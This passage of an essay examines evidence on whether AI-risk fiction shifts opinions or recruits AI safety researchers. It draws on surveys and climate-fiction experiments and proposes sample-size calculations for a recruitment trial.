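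The remaining evidence comes from non-fiction. In the pilot reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 21% much more concerned. This is a weaker design, because asking people whether a text has just changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the probability that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, helped write the study, so he had an interest in the result. Half of the audience already put the risk at 50% or more before the event,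 which few members of the general public would do.

People who knew less about the subject tended to change their estimates more, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change. If stories work the same way, a prize story would have the least effect on readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, most of whom have already heard the argument.

A story about extinction may also be the wrong choice for mobilising voters. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. This matters little for recruiting researchers, because a problem that bores most of the public may still interest a mathematics student.

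No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI-risk story and then followed their careers. Researchers don't take for granted that a single session will shift even opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a "Doomsday" packet of alarming articles specifically to check whether one session could produce a detectable change.

### Who reads climate fiction

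Climate fiction is the best-studied parallel to fiction about AI risk. Its writers also describe a large future danger and often hope to change minds. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 climate-themed works, from Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* to obscure thrillers. They were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and compared with 205 randomly sampled users of the site.

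| | Climate fiction readers | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Worried about climate change a great deal or a fair amount | 72.3% | 57.4% |

Mechanical Turk's users differ from the general public, so Schneider-Mayerson extrapolated the last row to the whole country. By his estimate, about 81% of Americans who had read a climate novel were worried, against 64% of all Americans. The novels may have caused some of the worry, but he thought it more likely that worried people had chosen to read them. Most such books state their subject on the back cover, so they make poor "Trojan horses" for reaching unconcerned readers. He still saw some value in them, since readers who move from concerned to alarmed are much more likely to act.

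HPMOR had an advantage because its title presents it as a Harry Potter story. A reader could start it with no opinion about AI risk and learn about the risk later from Yudkowsky's other writing. FLI's 2024 and 2025 contests were for work that was openly about AI risk. If AI fiction draws readers the way climate fiction does, such work will mostly attract people who are already interested.

Schneider-Mayerson also asked readers how they had found their book. About 44% had a personal recommendation and 27% had read a good review, while only 2.5% had read the book for a class. Personal contact also mattered in Rose's survey, and a contest that ends when it publishes its winners does little to create that contact.

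The readers' own accounts are mixed. An IT administrator in Tennessee said that climate change had been "more theoretical" to him before he read a fictional history of the collapse of Western civilisation. He passed the book on to his wife and son. A writer in Minnesota, who already believed much of what he read in Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, said it hadn't influenced him at all. Many readers had intensely negative feelings afterwards, which Schneider-Mayerson feared could discourage people from acting.

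### How long the effect lasts

In 2020 Schneider-Mayerson and five colleagues published a controlled experiment on climate fiction. They recruited Americans who liked reading fiction and were moderately worried about the climate, according to the environmental news site Grist. Climate novels sold in bookshops may seldom reach such moderately worried people. The researchers randomly gave each person a dystopian climate story by Bacigalupi, a realist one by Helen Simpson, or an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace.

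Both climate stories made readers more worried that global warming would harm them and future generations, and more inclined to expect disasters and poverty. The two stories had about equal effects, which Schneider-Mayerson called "small to medium in size" in Lit Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*. When the researchers contacted the same people a month later, the differences from the control group were no longer statistically significant. A smaller effect could have persisted undetected, but most of the change had evidently gone. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* adds that the researchers would expect a novel to have larger and longer-lasting effects than a short story.

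Changes in attitude also faded in other studies. In *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, viewers often still held some of their new opinions seven to ten days after watching a climate episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary*, though the effect was shrinking. The Austen novelist cited an experiment in which first-year psychology students read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a non-fiction book about food. Their attitudes moved towards the book's, but a year later had mostly returned to those of students who hadn't read it.

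Moving people emotionally is easier than getting them to act. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested climate messages written as letters from the future. Participants felt more empathy with people living in 2050, but their support for climate policy and their donations did not detectably change. Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025) describes an experiment with more encouraging results. Stories that mixed hope with dread aroused both feelings in American and Indian readers, and in India those feelings led to stronger intentions to act.

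Helping to write a story may change people more than reading one. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers had people write about their own lives under different government policies, with an AI suggesting how to continue. The writers felt 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations closer to the risks than people who read a ready-made story. Their policy opinions moved by 0.54 on satellite security but only 0.16 on science funding. Suzy Shepherd and FLI's other entrants also learned about AI risk by writing, and a contest may well change its entrants more than its readers.

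Schneider-Mayerson has since argued, in Rice University's *Study finds climate change missing from stories shaping modern culture*, that how often environmental themes appear across a culture has more influence than any individual work. If he is right, a funder who pays for a few prize-winning stories a year shouldn't expect much change in public opinion.

### Why averages can miss a recruit

An average shift in opinion is weak evidence about recruitment, which may depend on a large effect on very few readers. Suppose one story raises every reader's concern by 0.2 standard deviations and recruits nobody. Another raises the concern of one reader in 1,000 by three standard deviations, and that reader becomes a researcher. If the other 999 are unaffected, the second story's average effect is 0.003 standard deviations.

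An experiment needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the first story's effect, and about 1.7 million per group for the second's. By the standards of any of the experiments above, the first story would therefore have succeeded and the second failed. In a footnote to his 2018 survey, Schneider-Mayerson acknowledged that a book could matter by strongly affecting a few influential people, as Ayn Rand's novels have, but he set that possibility aside.

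Small average shifts could also produce recruits by moving a few more people past the threshold for entering the field. If interest in AI safety followed a bell curve and only the most interested person in every 1,000 entered the field, a story that permanently moved the whole curve up by 0.2 standard deviations would put 1.9 people in every 1,000 past the same threshold, almost twice as many. If only a tenth of the shift lasted, the increase would be about 7%.

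This calculation assumes that the people nearest the threshold move as much as everyone else. The Harvard result suggests they may not, because the people who knew most about AI risk changed their estimates least. The calculation also assumes that a reader's attitude leads to a career, but the steps in between depend on workshops, courses and people who answer emails. The effect wore off in the climate experiments, which is discouraging for commissioned fiction, but a few readers might still act before it fades.

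### A trial that could detect recruitment

A trial of whether stories recruit researchers would have to count how many readers go on to careers in AI-risk research, or at least take steps towards them. The best participants would be mathematics and computing students aged around 20, the median age at which Rose's respondents first came across these ideas. Experimenters would randomly give each student an AI-risk story, an essay with the same information, or an unrelated story. Comparing the first two groups would show whether fiction had an effect that plain argument didn't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar design in which AI experts read one of four texts, including a vivid scenario of the near future and a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction.

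The number of students depends on how many would enter the field anyway. Nobody has measured this, so assume it is one in 500 within five years, and that the story doubles it to one in 250. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate without the story and p₂ the rate with it. Here p₁ is 0.002 and p₂ is 0.004, so n is about 11,700. The trial would expect about 23 researchers in the group with the unrelated story and 47 among the story's readers.

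| Outcome | Rate without the story | Rate with it | Students in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters AI safety research, and the story doubles the rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250 | 11,700 |
| The same, but the story raises the rate by half | 1 in 500 | 1 in 333 | 39,100 |
| The story doubles the rate, but only 30% of students read it | 1 in 500 | 1 in 385 | 100,000 |
| Applies for AI safety training, and the story doubles the rate | 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
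| The same, but only 30% of students read it | 2% | 2.6% | 9,800 |

Counting applications instead of careers makes the trial about ten times smaller. With the students' permission, the experimenters could check training programmes' records instead of relying on survey replies. Some applicants won't go on to careers in the field, but if a story didn't even increase applications, there would be little reason to wait five years to count careers.

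A short prize-winning story would be fairly cheap to test. Paying 35,100 students in three groups $5 each to read for 20 minutes would cost about $175,000 before staff and follow-up, close to what 80,000 Hours spent on its *AI 2027* video. At the same rate of $15 an hour, paying just one of those groups to read HPMOR for 44 hours would cost $7.7 million, and students paid to read the novel might not respond as its fans did.

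Giving away copies would be more natural, but many students wouldn't read them. Samin's 6,000 sets in storage would be too few even if every recipient finished the novel. With 6,000 similar students as a comparison group, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting an increase from one in 500 to one in 250.

Comparing commissioned fiction with unplanned fiction would be harder still. If an unplanned story doubled the rate and a commissioned one raised it by half, an experiment would need about 55,000 readers of each to detect the difference.

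A cheaper study would start with the researchers, as epidemiologists start with patients when a disease is rare. Its organisers would ask AI safety researchers whether they had read HPMOR before entering the field, and ask the same of graduates of similar age, degree and ability who went into other work. If 30% of the researchers and 20% of the others had read it, about 290 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. That wouldn't prove that the novel recruited anyone, because the same temperament might lead people both to read it and to work on AI safety. But if the two groups were equally likely to have read it, HPMOR would be unlikely to have brought in a large share of the field.
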